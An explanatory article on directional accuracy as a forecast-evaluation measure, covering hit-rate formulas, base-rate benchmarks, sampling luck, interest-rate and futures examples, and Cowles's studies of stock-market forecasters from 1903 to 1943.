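# Directional accuracy: judging forecasts by whether they get the sign of the next change right

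## What directional accuracy measures and how a hit rate is computed

Directional accuracy measures whether forecasts get the direction of change right. A forecast that unemployment will be higher next month than it is now, for example, is correct if unemployment rises by any amount. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that get the direction right. Some authors call it the success ratio, and others call it mean directional accuracy. These terms mostly mean the same thing, but the formula has a few versions that can give different results for the same forecasts.

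The main argument for scoring forecasts this way is that many decisions have only two options, such as buying or selling a contract. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, observe that economic decisions often rest on forecasts of upward or downward movement, though they think the size of the movement should count too. In some fields the sign has a meaning of its own. For example, a rise in monthly deaths from armed conflict is escalation and a fall is de-escalation. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, point out that these have very different implications.

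To write the measure down, let Aₜ be the actual value in period t, Aₜ₋₁ the value one period earlier, which the forecaster already knew, and Fₜ the forecast. Then:

hit rate = (number of periods in which sign(Fₜ − Aₜ₋₁) = sign(Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁)) ÷ (number of periods)

Here sign(x) is +1 if x is positive, −1 if x is negative and 0 if x is zero. The predicted change is Fₜ − Aₜ₋₁, and the actual change is Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁. *What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) applies this rule to forecasts of the carbon price.

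### A worked example

In an invented example, a series starts at 100 and runs for ten months, and two forecasters, A and B, each predict the next month's value.

| Month | Last value | Actual value | A's forecast | A's direction | B's forecast | B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 99 | wrong | 110 | right |
| 2 | 101 | 102 | 100 | wrong | 112 | right |
| 3 | 102 | 101 | 101 | right | 90 | right |
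| 4 | 101 | 103 | 102 | right | 115 | right |
| 5 | 103 | 104 | 102 | wrong | 113 | right |
| 6 | 104 | 103 | 105 | wrong | 114 | wrong |
| 7 | 103 | 104 | 104 | right | 95 | wrong |
| 8 | 104 | 106 | 105 | right | 116 | right |
| 9 | 106 | 105 | 107 | wrong | 96 | right |
| 10 | 105 | 106 | 104 | wrong | 116 | right |

In month 1 the value rose from 100 to 101. Forecaster A had predicted a fall to 99, which was only 2 units out but in the wrong direction. Forecaster B had predicted a rise to 110, which was 9 units out but in the right direction. Over the ten months A misses by 1.4 units on average and B by 10, yet A's hit rate is 40% and B's is 80%. The no-change forecast, which repeats the last value every month, misses by only 1.2 units on average, less than either forecaster, but it has no meaningful hit rate because it never predicts a direction.

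The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a guide for university teachers, gives a more extreme example. A series rises by 0.5 every period. One forecast is always for a fall of 0.5, an error of 1, and another is always for a rise of 100.5, an error of 100. An investor who only has to choose between buying and selling a futures contract should prefer the second forecast, because it always gets the direction right.

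*The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics* (2026) gives a real example similar to forecaster A. It describes two models that continue the paths of 55 quantities in a simulated system of ten quantum bits. Forecast paths can have tiny, rapid wiggles around the true path. These barely affect the average error, but they keep reversing the sign of the step from one moment to the next, and the simpler model's directional accuracy stayed near 50% until the researchers smoothed its output. A forecast can also fail in the opposite way, rising and falling at the right moments but getting the size of the swings badly wrong.

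Like every version of the measure, the one in the same paper counts a barely missed direction and a badly missed one as equally wrong. This makes it possible to compare scores across quantities with different units and ranges. The paper also calls a high directional accuracy "necessary, but not sufficient" for an accurate forecast. Given the wiggles it describes, even "necessary" seems too strong if a forecast that stays very near the true path counts as accurate.

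### The two-by-two table

Sorting B's ten calls by what B said and what then happened gives four counts.

| | Value rose | Value fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B said "up" | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B said "down" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The correct calls lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so the hit rate is (6 + 2) ÷ 10, or 80%. *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024) labels the cells hits (6 here), false alarms (1), misses (1) and correct rejections (2). Its "hits" include only correctly forecast rises, while the hit rate used here also counts correctly forecast falls.

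The table gives more information than the percentage. A third forecaster who said "up" in every month but one, and whose single "down" was correct, would have called all seven rises and one of the three falls, which is also 80%. B called two of the three falls. That difference matters to anyone concerned about falls, so formal tests of directional skill start from the four counts.

### What to compare a hit rate with

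A forecaster who knows nothing can usually beat a coin toss by always making the same call. If a series rises 70% of the time, anyone who always says "up" scores 70%, while a fair coin gets half its calls right on average, however often the series rises. The share of periods in which the series rises is its base rate, and the score from always making the same call is the constant-call benchmark. People tend to compare B's 80% with the coin's 50%, but the invented series rose in seven months of ten, so B made one more correct call than always saying "up" would have produced. The documentation for macroforecast's *success_ratio*, a software routine that computes the hit rate, includes the same warning that a forecast that is always positive can score 0.7 on a series that tends to grow.

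The trap is easy to fall into. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, started from a result that looked excellent. A version of TimesFM, Google's general-purpose forecasting model, further trained on share prices, had reached a hit rate of 77.8% on about 45 test windows. Cheung rebuilt the conditions and ran them on a much larger set of stocks that the model had not seen in training. Over a horizon of 128 trading days, about six months, the model was right 62.6% of the time. Saying "up" every time was right 70.4% of the time. The market had been rising, and that was enough to make a model with less success than a fixed answer look skilled. (Cheung's stocks were all current members of their index, so companies that had done badly and dropped out were missing, which pushes the base rate up further.)

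The hit rate is uninformative when almost all changes have the same sign. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly estimate of the change in US payroll employment. From January 2012 to December 2025, the first estimate was positive in 163 of the 167 months that had one, so forecasting "up" every month would have scored 98%. A forecaster who predicted all four falls but also gave five false warnings would have scored slightly less, 97%, and been far more useful. Beating the constant forecast is a good minimum to ask of someone who claims a high hit rate, but a lower score does not prove that the forecasts were worthless.

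### Choices that change the score

Two people can correctly score the same forecasts and get different hit rates. One reason is that they may measure the predicted change from different points. The formula above measures it from the last actual value. The software routine *MeanDirectionalAccuracy* from yohou measures it from the previous forecast, so a forecast counts as "up" if it is higher than the one before it. The quantum paper also does this after its first step, which is sensible because its models must continue each path for 300 steps without seeing new actual values. The rule is odd for a forecaster who issues a new number each month. B's forecast fell from 115 in month 4 to 113 in month 5, so the rule scores it as "down", even though the last actual value was 103 and B plainly expected a rise. Under this rule, B gets six of nine directions right, or 67%.

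The horizon matters because the base rate changes with it. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik, 2026) tested predictions of whether the US dollar would rise against the Canadian dollar. The best model was right 66.08% of the time one hour ahead and 63.22% a day ahead. The constant call scored 63.05% at one hour but only 51.14% at a day, so the model's lead grew from 3 percentage points to 12. Longer horizons also leave fewer separate predictions to score. Cheung's smaller group of stocks had only a few dozen non-overlapping windows of 128 trading days per test period.

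Hit-rate formulas differ in how they treat a forecast of no change. Under the strict formula, such a forecast is right only when the value stays exactly the same, which hardly ever happens for a price with several decimals. *What drives the European carbon market?* treats any hit rate above 0.5 as a gain over the no-change forecast, but by its own definition of the sign, that forecast would score close to zero. A coin toss would score about 0.5. *A new hybrid approach for crude oil price forecasting* (2020) multiplies the predicted change by the actual change and counts a success if the product is zero or more, so repeating the last oil price every time would score 100%. This probably made little difference to the paper's own models, whose forecasts would rarely equal the last price to every decimal. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) scores only the cases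 in which the price moved, so a forecast of no change is always wrong.

Kodeih and colleagues count everything that is not a rise as "down", and they fill the hours when the market is closed with the last available rate. Currency markets close for roughly 48 of the 168 hours in a week, or 28.6%. If all of those hours count as "down" one hour ahead and the rest split evenly, "down" makes up 64% of the total, close to the 63.05% in the test data. Weekends alone could therefore explain the imbalance, and they may also explain much of the model's accuracy. Rises made up 36.95% of the test cases one hour ahead. If they all came while the market was open, and closed hours made up the usual 28.6% of cases, then a rule of saying "up" while the market is open and "down" while it is closed would be right for every rise and every closed hour. Those add up to about 65.5% of cases, compared with the model's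 66.08%.

The organisers of a competition to forecast armed conflict in Africa wanted one score for both size and sign. They took the ordinary error and added a penalty whenever the forecast and the outcome lay on opposite sides of a band around zero, about 5% either way. A forecast of no change sits inside the band, so it never incurs the penalty, and it beat every model the teams entered on this score. Bracher and colleagues report that it averaged 0.374, against 0.385 for a combination of models (lower is better), although the combination had a much lower squared error, 0.559 against 0.800. They also show that a forecaster who is unsure of the sign has an incentive to stay close to zero under such a score.

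The line between "up" and "down" can also be drawn somewhere other than zero. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) compares a company's earnings with those of the same quarter a year before and treats any change smaller than 5% as no change, giving three possible answers instead of two. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) draws the line at the consensus, the average of several forecasts of a company's results, and counts a success when a method correctly places the result above or below it. Its methods had average success rates of 79% to 82% over 23 companies and 24 quarters, which it compares with 66% for a commercial forecaster. This comparison means little unless we know how often the results in each sample beat the consensus.

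A hit rate depends on the threshold that separates one direction from the other. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figures for gross domestic product (GDP), its estimates for 1983 to 2009 correctly showed whether real GDP was rising or falling 97% of the time, but whether growth was speeding up only about 72% of the time. The second question is harder because growth is nearly always above zero but is above the previous quarter's growth only about half the time.

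Official statistics are revised after publication, so a correct call can become wrong years later. Fixler, de Francisco and Kanal (2021), in *The Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income*, found that early estimates of GDP growth in current dollars had the same sign as the latest ones 95% of the time between 1996 and 2018. The exceptions are likely to occur when growth is close to zero, which is when people argue about its direction. In September 2024 the government changed its figure for the second quarter of 2022 from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3% (Stars and Stripes, 2024), so a forecast of contraction that had counted as right for two years became wrong. Payroll estimates can change sign faster. The first estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000 jobs, the second a gain of 14,000 and the third a loss of 13,000. Scoring against either first or revised estimates is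 defensible if the scorer chooses beforehand. First estimates suit a forecaster who was trying to anticipate the announcement, while revised ones suit a forecaster who was trying to describe the economy.

### How far luck can move a hit rate

Suppose that each call is right with the same probability p, and that the calls are independent, so that knowing how one turned out gives no help in guessing another. The number of hits in n calls then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

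P(k hits) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 56 of them (5.5%) contain eight or more heads. If twenty people tossed coins instead of forecasting, about one would do at least as well as B.

The usual summary of this scatter is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's hit rate and the true probability p. Each call adds 1 or 0 to the count of hits, with variance p(1−p). The variances of independent calls add up, so the count over n calls has variance np(1−p). The hit rate is the count divided by n, so its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5, that is 15.8 percentage points with 10 calls, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000.

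## Interest-rate forecasts: when the sign matters more than the size of the error

Firms buy professional economic forecasts even though, by the usual measures of error, a naive rule such as predicting "no change" often does about as well. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that the firms were behaving sensibly and economists were using the wrong measures. One of those measures is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Leitch and Tanner compared such measures with the profit a trader would have made by following the forecasts.

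The forecasts were for the interest rate on US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. The trades were in Treasury-bill futures, contracts to buy or sell bills at a later date for a price agreed today. *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) describes a trading rule similar to one of Leitch and Tanner's. The trader buys one contract if the price is forecast to rise, sells one if it is forecast to fall, and keeps that position until the forecast changes direction. Bill prices fall when interest rates rise, so the trader sells when rates are forecast to rise.

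Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit, but root mean squared error was not. The correlation between root mean squared error and profit was often positive, meaning that forecasts with larger errors tended to earn more.

A little algebra shows how a forecast can be worth trading on and still lose to "no change" on error. Let f be the predicted change and a the actual change. The squared errors are:

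forecast: (f − a)² = a² − f(2a − f)

no change: a²

A forecast of a rate change has a smaller error than a no-change forecast only if it gets the direction right and the predicted change is less than twice the actual change. Suppose the rate is 5.00% and a forecaster predicts 5.50%. If the rate rises to 5.20%, the forecaster is off by 0.30 percentage points and the no-change forecast by only 0.20. But a trader who followed the forecaster and sold a futures contract at a price matching the 5.00% rate would have made money, while the no-change forecast would not have suggested any trade.

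Forecasters may have reasons to overshoot in this way. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the panel of economists whose forecasts the Wall Street Journal has published twice a year since 1981. Economists whose firms were named after them made interest-rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the panel's average than the others' forecasts, perhaps because they had the most to gain from being right when everyone else was wrong. If exaggeration only makes a predicted move larger, it increases the squared error without changing the trade.

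Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, applied the same idea to forecasts of gross national product, a measure of a country's output. The professional forecasts beat the cheaper alternatives on direction, and directional accuracy had no systematic relationship with the error measures used in earlier studies. This is weaker evidence that the forecasts were worth their price, because Leitch and Tanner took the link between direction and profit from their work on interest rates, and people don't trade output the way they trade Treasury bills. A no-change forecast is also easy to beat on direction.

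### Decisions with two options

When someone has two options, a forecast matters only if it changes which one they choose. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, Granger and Pesaran use a decision problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions to connect forecast accuracy to forecast value.

Suppose a company borrows $10 million for a year. It can fix the interest rate at 5.3% or accept a floating rate, which will average 6.0% if rates rise and 4.8% if they fall. The table gives the interest it would pay.

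| | Rates rise | Rates fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rate | $530,000 | $530,000 |
| Let it float | $600,000 | $480,000 |

Fixing the rate saves the company $70,000 if rates rise and costs it an extra $50,000 if they fall. If p is the probability of a rise, fixing is cheaper on average when 70p is greater than 50(1 − p), or when p is above 50/120, about 42%. The company should therefore fix if the forecast probability of a rise is 45% or 95%, but not if it is 40%. At 45%, it should fix even though a forecast of a fall is more likely to get the direction right.

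The costs also determine which kind of mistake matters more. Two forecasters in the previous section both scored 80%. B correctly predicted six of seven rises and two of three falls, while the more optimistic forecaster correctly predicted all seven rises and one fall. Suppose the company takes ten such loans and fixes the rate whenever its forecaster says "up". Compared with always floating, it saves 6 × $70,000 − 1 × $50,000 = $370,000 with B and 7 × $70,000 − 2 × $50,000 = $390,000 with the other forecaster.

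If the bank instead charges 5.8% for a fixed rate, fixing saves only $20,000 when rates rise and costs an extra $100,000 when they fall. With the same forecasts and outcomes as before, following B now saves the company $20,000 over the ten loans, while following the other forecaster costs it $60,000. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision_Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts this way, by the average value the decision maker gets from them. Their later paper also connects tests of market timing used in finance with the Kuipers score used in meteorology. That score is the share of rises correctly forecast minus the share of falls wrongly forecast as rises.

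Judging a forecast only by its direction is harder to justify the more choices its user has. A trader who buys ten contracts when expecting a large move and one when expecting a small move needs to know the size of the move as well as its sign. So does a central bank choosing between a quarter-point and a half-point increase.

### Being right often and losing money

Even a trader who always buys or sells one contract can have a high hit rate and lose money. A futures contract on $1 million of three-month bills gains or loses $25 for each hundredth of a percentage point that the interest rate moves. Suppose two forecasters, C and D, predict the direction of ten moves, eight of 0.05 percentage points and two of 0.30 percentage points.

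| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Small moves called correctly | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Large moves called correctly | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| Profit before trading costs | −$500 | +$1,250 |

C makes $125 on each of eight trades and loses $750 on each of the other two. When each loss is six times each gain, a trader needs to be right more than six times out of seven, or about 86%, to make money.

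The other difficulty is that the direction of the price may not decide whether a trade is profitable. Moosa and Vaz (2015) argue in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. Interest payments are one reason. Suppose a trader borrows at 2% in one currency and lends at 6% in another, expecting the second currency to rise. If it falls by 3% over the year, the trader got the direction wrong but still makes about 1%. A trader who correctly predicted the fall and took the opposite position loses about 1%. The first trade breaks even when the currency falls by nearly 4%, so the line between "up" and "down" should be drawn there.

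Treasury-bill futures have a similar problem. If the rate is 5.0% but the futures price already implies 5.4%, a trader who expects 5.2% should buy, even though 5.2% is a rise from the current rate. If the forecast came true, a trader who had sold would lose money, but a hit rate based on changes from the latest interest rate would still count the forecast as correct.

Moosa and Vaz nevertheless found that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. They tested three exchange-rate models on 45 currency pairs: one based on money supply and related economic conditions, one on differences in price levels and one on the exchange rate's own past. Direction can fail as a guide to a single trade and still be a fairly good guide over many. Their result and Leitch and Tanner's both favour direction over error size as a stand-in for profit, but neither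 shows that direction is better than calculating the profit itself, when that is possible.

### How much a hit rate is worth

Dorfman and McIntosh estimated what different levels of accuracy would have been worth in the corn and soybean futures markets in 1988. They took actual daily prices and generated artificial forecasts that were right with a chosen probability, scattering the mistakes at random over 250 trading days. They simulated 5,000 such years for each level of accuracy and charged $50 for each purchase and matching sale. The table shows what a year of trading one contract was worth to someone who hardly minded risk.

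| Accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

A trader who followed coin flips would change position on about half of the 250 days, which would cost roughly 125 × $50 = $6,250. That accounts for nearly all of the loss at a 50% hit rate. Linear interpolation between the figures gives a break-even hit rate of about 57% for corn and between 52% and 53% for soybeans. A 55% hit rate would therefore have lost money in corn but made money in soybeans, because soybean price moves were larger relative to trading costs.

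Their results also let us estimate how much luck affects profit. For traders with different attitudes to risk, Dorfman and McIntosh calculated the value of trading as average profit minus a risk penalty, which is half the variance of profit multiplied by a number that measures the trader's dislike of risk. Comparing two of these traders implies that, for corn at 60% accuracy, yearly profit averaged about $2,500 with a standard deviation of about $4,500. If profits roughly followed a bell curve, a trader with this level of accuracy would have lost money in nearly three simulated years out of ten.

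Even someone who cares only about money might detect skill sooner by counting correct calls than by measuring profit, and this argument for the hit rate does not depend on Leitch and Tanner's result. Over 250 calls, the standard error of a hit rate is about 3 percentage points, so a forecaster with 60% accuracy is about three standard errors above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The gap in profit between the forecaster and a coin-tosser is about $8,700, or only 1.9 standard deviations. The simulation favours the hit rate, though, because it makes mistakes equally likely on quiet and hectic days. Counting correct calls would never expose a forecaster like C, whose mistakes fall on the hectic days, when they matter.

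Dorfman and McIntosh also ran a more realistic test, using hog-price forecasts from an economic model, a statistical time-series model and a pair of experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, a simulated trader followed whichever source had done best over the previous four quarters. The trader earned an average of $341 a quarter when choosing by squared error and $669 when choosing by past profit. They concluded that squared error was far inferior. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so over 64 quarters each average has a standard error of about $260. The difference is consistent with Leitch and Tanner's finding but adds little evidence for it. Dorfman and McIntosh did not test choosing by hit rate.

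### Weighting each call by the size of the move

An obvious fix, which Blaskowitz and Herwartz recommend, is to give more credit for getting the direction of large moves right. In the simplest form of their score, a forecaster gains the size of the actual move for a correct call and loses the same amount for a wrong one. The size of the predicted change does not matter, so one very large forecast cannot ruin a forecaster's score as it can with squared errors.

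Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, turned the weighted version into a formal test. Their excess-profitability test measures the return from buying when the forecast is positive and selling when it is negative, compared with a benchmark. Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric retrospection and monitoring of predictability of financial returns*, sets it beside the Pesaran–Timmermann test, which asks whether a hit rate is higher than it would be if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. The two tests differ in only one ingredient. Let x be the forecast and y the actual return. Then the quantities behind the tests are:

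direction: average of [sign(x) × sign(y)] − average of sign(x) × average of sign(y)

profit: average of [sign(x) × y] − average of sign(x) × average of y

The term after the minus sign is the average result of issuing the same proportion of "buy" and "sell" signals at random. Subtracting it removes the credit for always signalling "buy" in a rising market.

For C and D, let x and y be the predicted and actual changes in the interest rate. Suppose the ten moves were four small rises, four small falls, one large rise and one large fall. The average change is then zero, so the benchmark is zero too. C scores 0.6 on direction but loses 0.02 percentage points per trade, while D scores zero on direction but gains 0.05 points per trade.

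For anyone considering hiring D, the profit is only about 1.1 times its standard error, short of the 1.64 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. The two large moves account for 90% of the variance in the ten changes, so D's apparent skill depends mostly on two predictions. Weighting by size can mean that a sample with many predictions provides only as much evidence as a much smaller one.

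Anatolyev simulated share returns in which each week's return partly continued the previous week's, using figures based on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The profit test generally detected this pattern more often than the directional test, because the size of the simulated returns carried useful information that the directional test did not use.

Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, developed further tests for cases in which getting extreme events wrong is especially harmful. Euro–dollar exchange-rate forecasts from the World Economic Survey, run by Germany's ifo Institute, showed some profitability and accuracy but did not beat a simple time-series model. The results differed for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, where extreme values were not the main source of the forecasts' value up to two quarters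 ahead. At those horizons, the forecasts were useful for more than catching a few large moves, which is reassuring about the ordinary hit rate in this case.

### The Wall Street Journal panel

If buyers of interest-rate forecasts want to know the direction of change, forecasters should be able to predict it. In *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts*, Greer (2003) examined one-year forecasts for the 30-year government bond by the Wall Street Journal's economists from 1984 to 1998. Few individual forecasters did significantly better than chance at the 5% level, but the hit rate for their pooled forecasts was significant. Two tests that account for how often rates rose and fell, including the Pesaran–Timmermann test, also indicated that the pooled forecasts would have been valuable to a user. Business and academic economists did not differ significantly in ability.

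Later authors have read this result in three ways. Mitchell and Pearce mention it among studies that found little evidence of directional skill. Spiwoks and Hein (2005), in *Forecasting the Past*, say it showed that the forecasts beat a random walk, a model whose best guess is always the current rate. *The reliability of interest rate forecasts in the Asia Pacific region* (2018) lists it as mixed. "Mixed" seems fairest, since the answer depends on whether one looks at the individuals or the pool.

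Pooling forecasts understates the role of luck when the forecasters are all predicting the same thing. Suppose 30 economists each made one call a year for 15 years. If all 450 calls were independent, the standard error of the pooled hit rate would be 2.4 percentage points. If the economists always agreed with one another, there would be only 15 separate calls, and the standard error would be 12.9 points. For a panel like this, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent calls that would carry the same information, lies between 15 and 450. Mitchell and Pearce's data suggest that agreement was common: in most of their surveys, the panel's errors on long-term rates were largely in the same direction. One-year forecasts issued every six months also overlap, which further reduces the effective sample size.

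Mitchell and Pearce's own tests were less favourable to the forecasters. They looked at six-month forecasts from 1982 to 2002, concentrating on 33 economists who had made at least 20. About two-thirds of them got the direction of the Treasury-bill rate right more than half the time, but none did significantly better than chance. For the long-term bond rate, about two-thirds were right less than half the time, and the panel's average forecast did significantly worse than chance.

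If a forecaster fails such a test, that alone is weak evidence that they lack skill. With 20 calls, a forecaster needs 15 correct to beat a fair coin at the 5% level, and someone whose true accuracy was 60% would manage that only about one time in eight. The failures of 33 forecasters on the bill rate are stronger evidence, although their results are not independent because they faced many of the same surprises.

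The panel did no better on the size of its errors. Only eight of the 33 forecasters had a smaller mean squared error than a "no change" forecast on the bill rate, and none did on the bond rate. Leitch and Tanner explain how forecasts with poor error scores could be worth buying, but most of these forecasters did poorly on both direction and error size.

One possible reason is that forecasters pay too much attention to where rates are now. Spiwoks and Hein examined 134 series of forecasts for US interest rates, with more than 14,000 data points from 1989 to 2004. All the series lagged behind actual rates, and most were worse than the no-change forecast. In January 1995, the average forecast for the ten-year government bond rate a year later was 7.9%, a local peak in the forecasts. The actual rate in January 1996 was 5.6%, a local low.

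A forecast that is consistently too high can also hide useful information. In Mitchell and Pearce's data, nine of the 33 forecasters had average errors on the bill rate that differed from zero at the 10% level, and all nine predicted too high on average. If a forecaster always adds half a percentage point to an otherwise good forecast, many predicted falls will become predicted rises, and the hit rate will suffer. But a reader who knows this can subtract the half-point and recover the correct direction.

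Pierdzioch (2015), in *A note on the directional accuracy of interest-rate forecasts*, used a method that can find this kind of information, the relative operating characteristic curve. For every possible cutoff between "up" and "down", the curve plots the share of rises correctly called against the share of falls wrongly called as rises. Pierdzioch found that interest-rate forecasts in the Livingston survey, another long-running survey of economists, often did contain useful information about direction. The survey and the method both differ from Mitchell and Pearce's, so it is hard to tell which accounts for the better result.

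A buyer would still need to identify the useful forecasts in advance. Greer (2005), in *Combination forecasting for directional accuracy*, tried two ways of using economists' past success at predicting the direction of interest rates. One gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and the other followed the forecaster with the best record, averaging any who tied. Neither did better than a coin toss or a simple average of everyone's forecasts.

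## Stock-market services of 1903 to 1943: the first tests against luck

Alfred Cowles, an American investor, published a stock-market newsletter until 1931, when he told subscribers that he did not know enough to predict the market. He then investigated whether anyone else could. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Cowles (1933) calculated how investors would have done by following published advice.

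The forecasts came from 24 financial publications and covered January 1928 to June 1932, which included the crash of 1929. In a passage reprinted by the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor, Cowles reported that the publications as a group did 4% a year worse than the average of random performances. A few of the forecasters could still have been skilled, but among 24 records some will look good by luck. Cowles therefore made 24 imaginary records by choosing random actions at random intervals. The most successful publications did no better than the best of these.

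The best of 24 random guessers will be well above average, so the best publication should be compared with the best random record. But 24 random records are too few for a precise test. If no publication had any skill, all 48 records would be due to luck, and a publication would have the best one half the time. Even if a publication had beaten every random record, that would have been weak evidence of skill. A modern computer could generate thousands of random records to show how often luck does as well as the best publication did.

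The worst publications tended to lose more than the worst imaginary record, and Cowles saw some evidence that this was more than bad luck. A habit of predicting rises could explain such losses. In 1931 the market fell 54%, while the publications issued sixteen bullish forecasts (predictions of a rise) for every three bearish ones (predictions of a fall). Someone who is nearly always bullish will usually do worse in a crash than someone who switches at random.

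### How Cowles scored a forecast

Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of the forecasters for longer. He tracked seven for 15½ years, to July 1943, and the other four for about 11 years. Two readers independently graded how bullish or bearish each forecast was, and Cowles averaged their grades. The average grade determined how much of an imaginary investor's money was in stocks until the next forecast, usually a week later.

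| Grade | Share in stocks | $100 after a 10% rise | $100 after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% bullish | 100% | $110.00 | $90.00 |
| 50% bullish | 75% | $107.50 | $92.50 |
| Doubtful | 50% | $105.00 | $95.00 |
| 50% bearish | 25% | $102.50 | $97.50 |
| 100% bearish | 0% | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The benchmark was the record of a portfolio that always had half its money in stocks. Cowles called it the "random forecasting record" because it represented the average of all possible forecasting results.

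In the first week of an example that Cowles invented, the market rises from 50 to 60, or 20%, and the forecaster is 100% bullish. The calculation is:

forecaster: 1 + 1 × 0.20 = 1.20

benchmark: 1 + ½ × 0.20 = 1.10

score: 1.20 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 0.09, or 9% ahead

In the second week the market rises another 25%, but the forecaster is 100% bearish and the investor holds only cash. The forecaster's total stays at 1.20 while the benchmark grows to 1.10 × 1.125 = 1.2375, so the forecaster is now 3% behind. One of the two calls was right, but the wrong one came in the week with the larger move. Cowles multiplied the weekly results together for the whole record and converted the final score to a yearly rate.

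Each week, a fully bullish or fully bearish forecaster gains or loses half the market's move relative to the benchmark. Apart from compounding, this gain or loss is half of Blaskowitz and Herwartz's size-weighted score. Unlike Anatolyev and Gerko's test, it includes the credit or blame for always leaning the same way.

### Optimists in a falling market

Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish, 1,107 doubtful and 1,085 bearish. But Cowles counted more months of bear markets (long declines) than of bull markets (long rises), 98 against 88, and share prices ended the period at about two-thirds of their starting level.

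Of the forecasts that were not doubtful, 81% were bullish. If the forecasters had spread these forecasts over the months without regard to the market, they would have matched its main trend about 0.81 × 0.47 + 0.19 × 0.53 = 48% of the time. Someone who was always bearish would have matched it 53% of the time.

Cowles also divided the period into 17 major swings. The forecasters' consensus was right in every bull market and wrong in every bear market, as it would have been if they had always been bullish.

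Cowles suspected a commercial motive, since readers prefer good news and cheerful forecasters therefore attract more of them. But he also thought history might have misled the forecasters. From 1871 to 1927, industrial shares had gained 3.8% a year before dividends and had never gone ten years without reaching a new high. In 1928, that record was a reasonable basis for expecting shares to rise most of the time, but it proved a bad guide to the next 15 years.

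On average the 11 forecasters beat the half-invested benchmark by 0.2% a year. This is slightly better than it sounds, because staying fully invested would have meant falling behind the benchmark. For any weekly change r,

(1 + r/2)² = 1 + r + r²/4

which is never less than 1 + r. If the market falls to two-thirds of its starting level, the half-invested record must therefore keep at least √(2/3), or 82%, of its money. That puts the fully invested record at least 1.3% a year behind. The forecasters' timing may have made up for some of their optimism. Or the survivors may have been better than the original group: according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, more than half of the 24 publications had shut down by the time of the second study. If the worst ones closed first, the 11 that Cowles could follow would make the group look better than it was.

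### The best of eleven

The best forecaster beat the benchmark by 6.02% a year. Cowles discounted this record because it was the best of 11, and one of 11 people with no ability might do very well by chance. He also noted that the worst forecaster fell short of the benchmark by almost as much, 5.62% a year.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 11 people each tossed a coin every week to decide whether to hold only stocks or only cash, and the market's yearly returns had a standard deviation of 30%, which is about right for those years. Each person would gain or lose half the market's move relative to the benchmark, so their yearly results would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, or 15 ÷ √15.5 = 3.8 points when averaged over 15½ years. The best of 11 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest coin-tosser would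 typically beat the benchmark by about 6% a year and the unluckiest would trail it by about 6%. The real forecasters probably agreed with one another more than coin-tossers would, which should have narrowed the gap between best and worst, but 6.02% is still not a surprising result for the best of 11.

Cowles then traced the best forecaster's record back to 1903. Three people had written the forecasts in turn, and the later ones were declared disciples of their predecessors. They tried to recognise when a long trend had reversed, not to predict the reversal, and then followed the new trend. This time Cowles included dividends, brokerage charges and interest on idle cash. Over 40 years an investor who followed the forecasts would have earned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% from holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial average. He warned that capital-gains tax might remove most of this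 3.3-point advantage.

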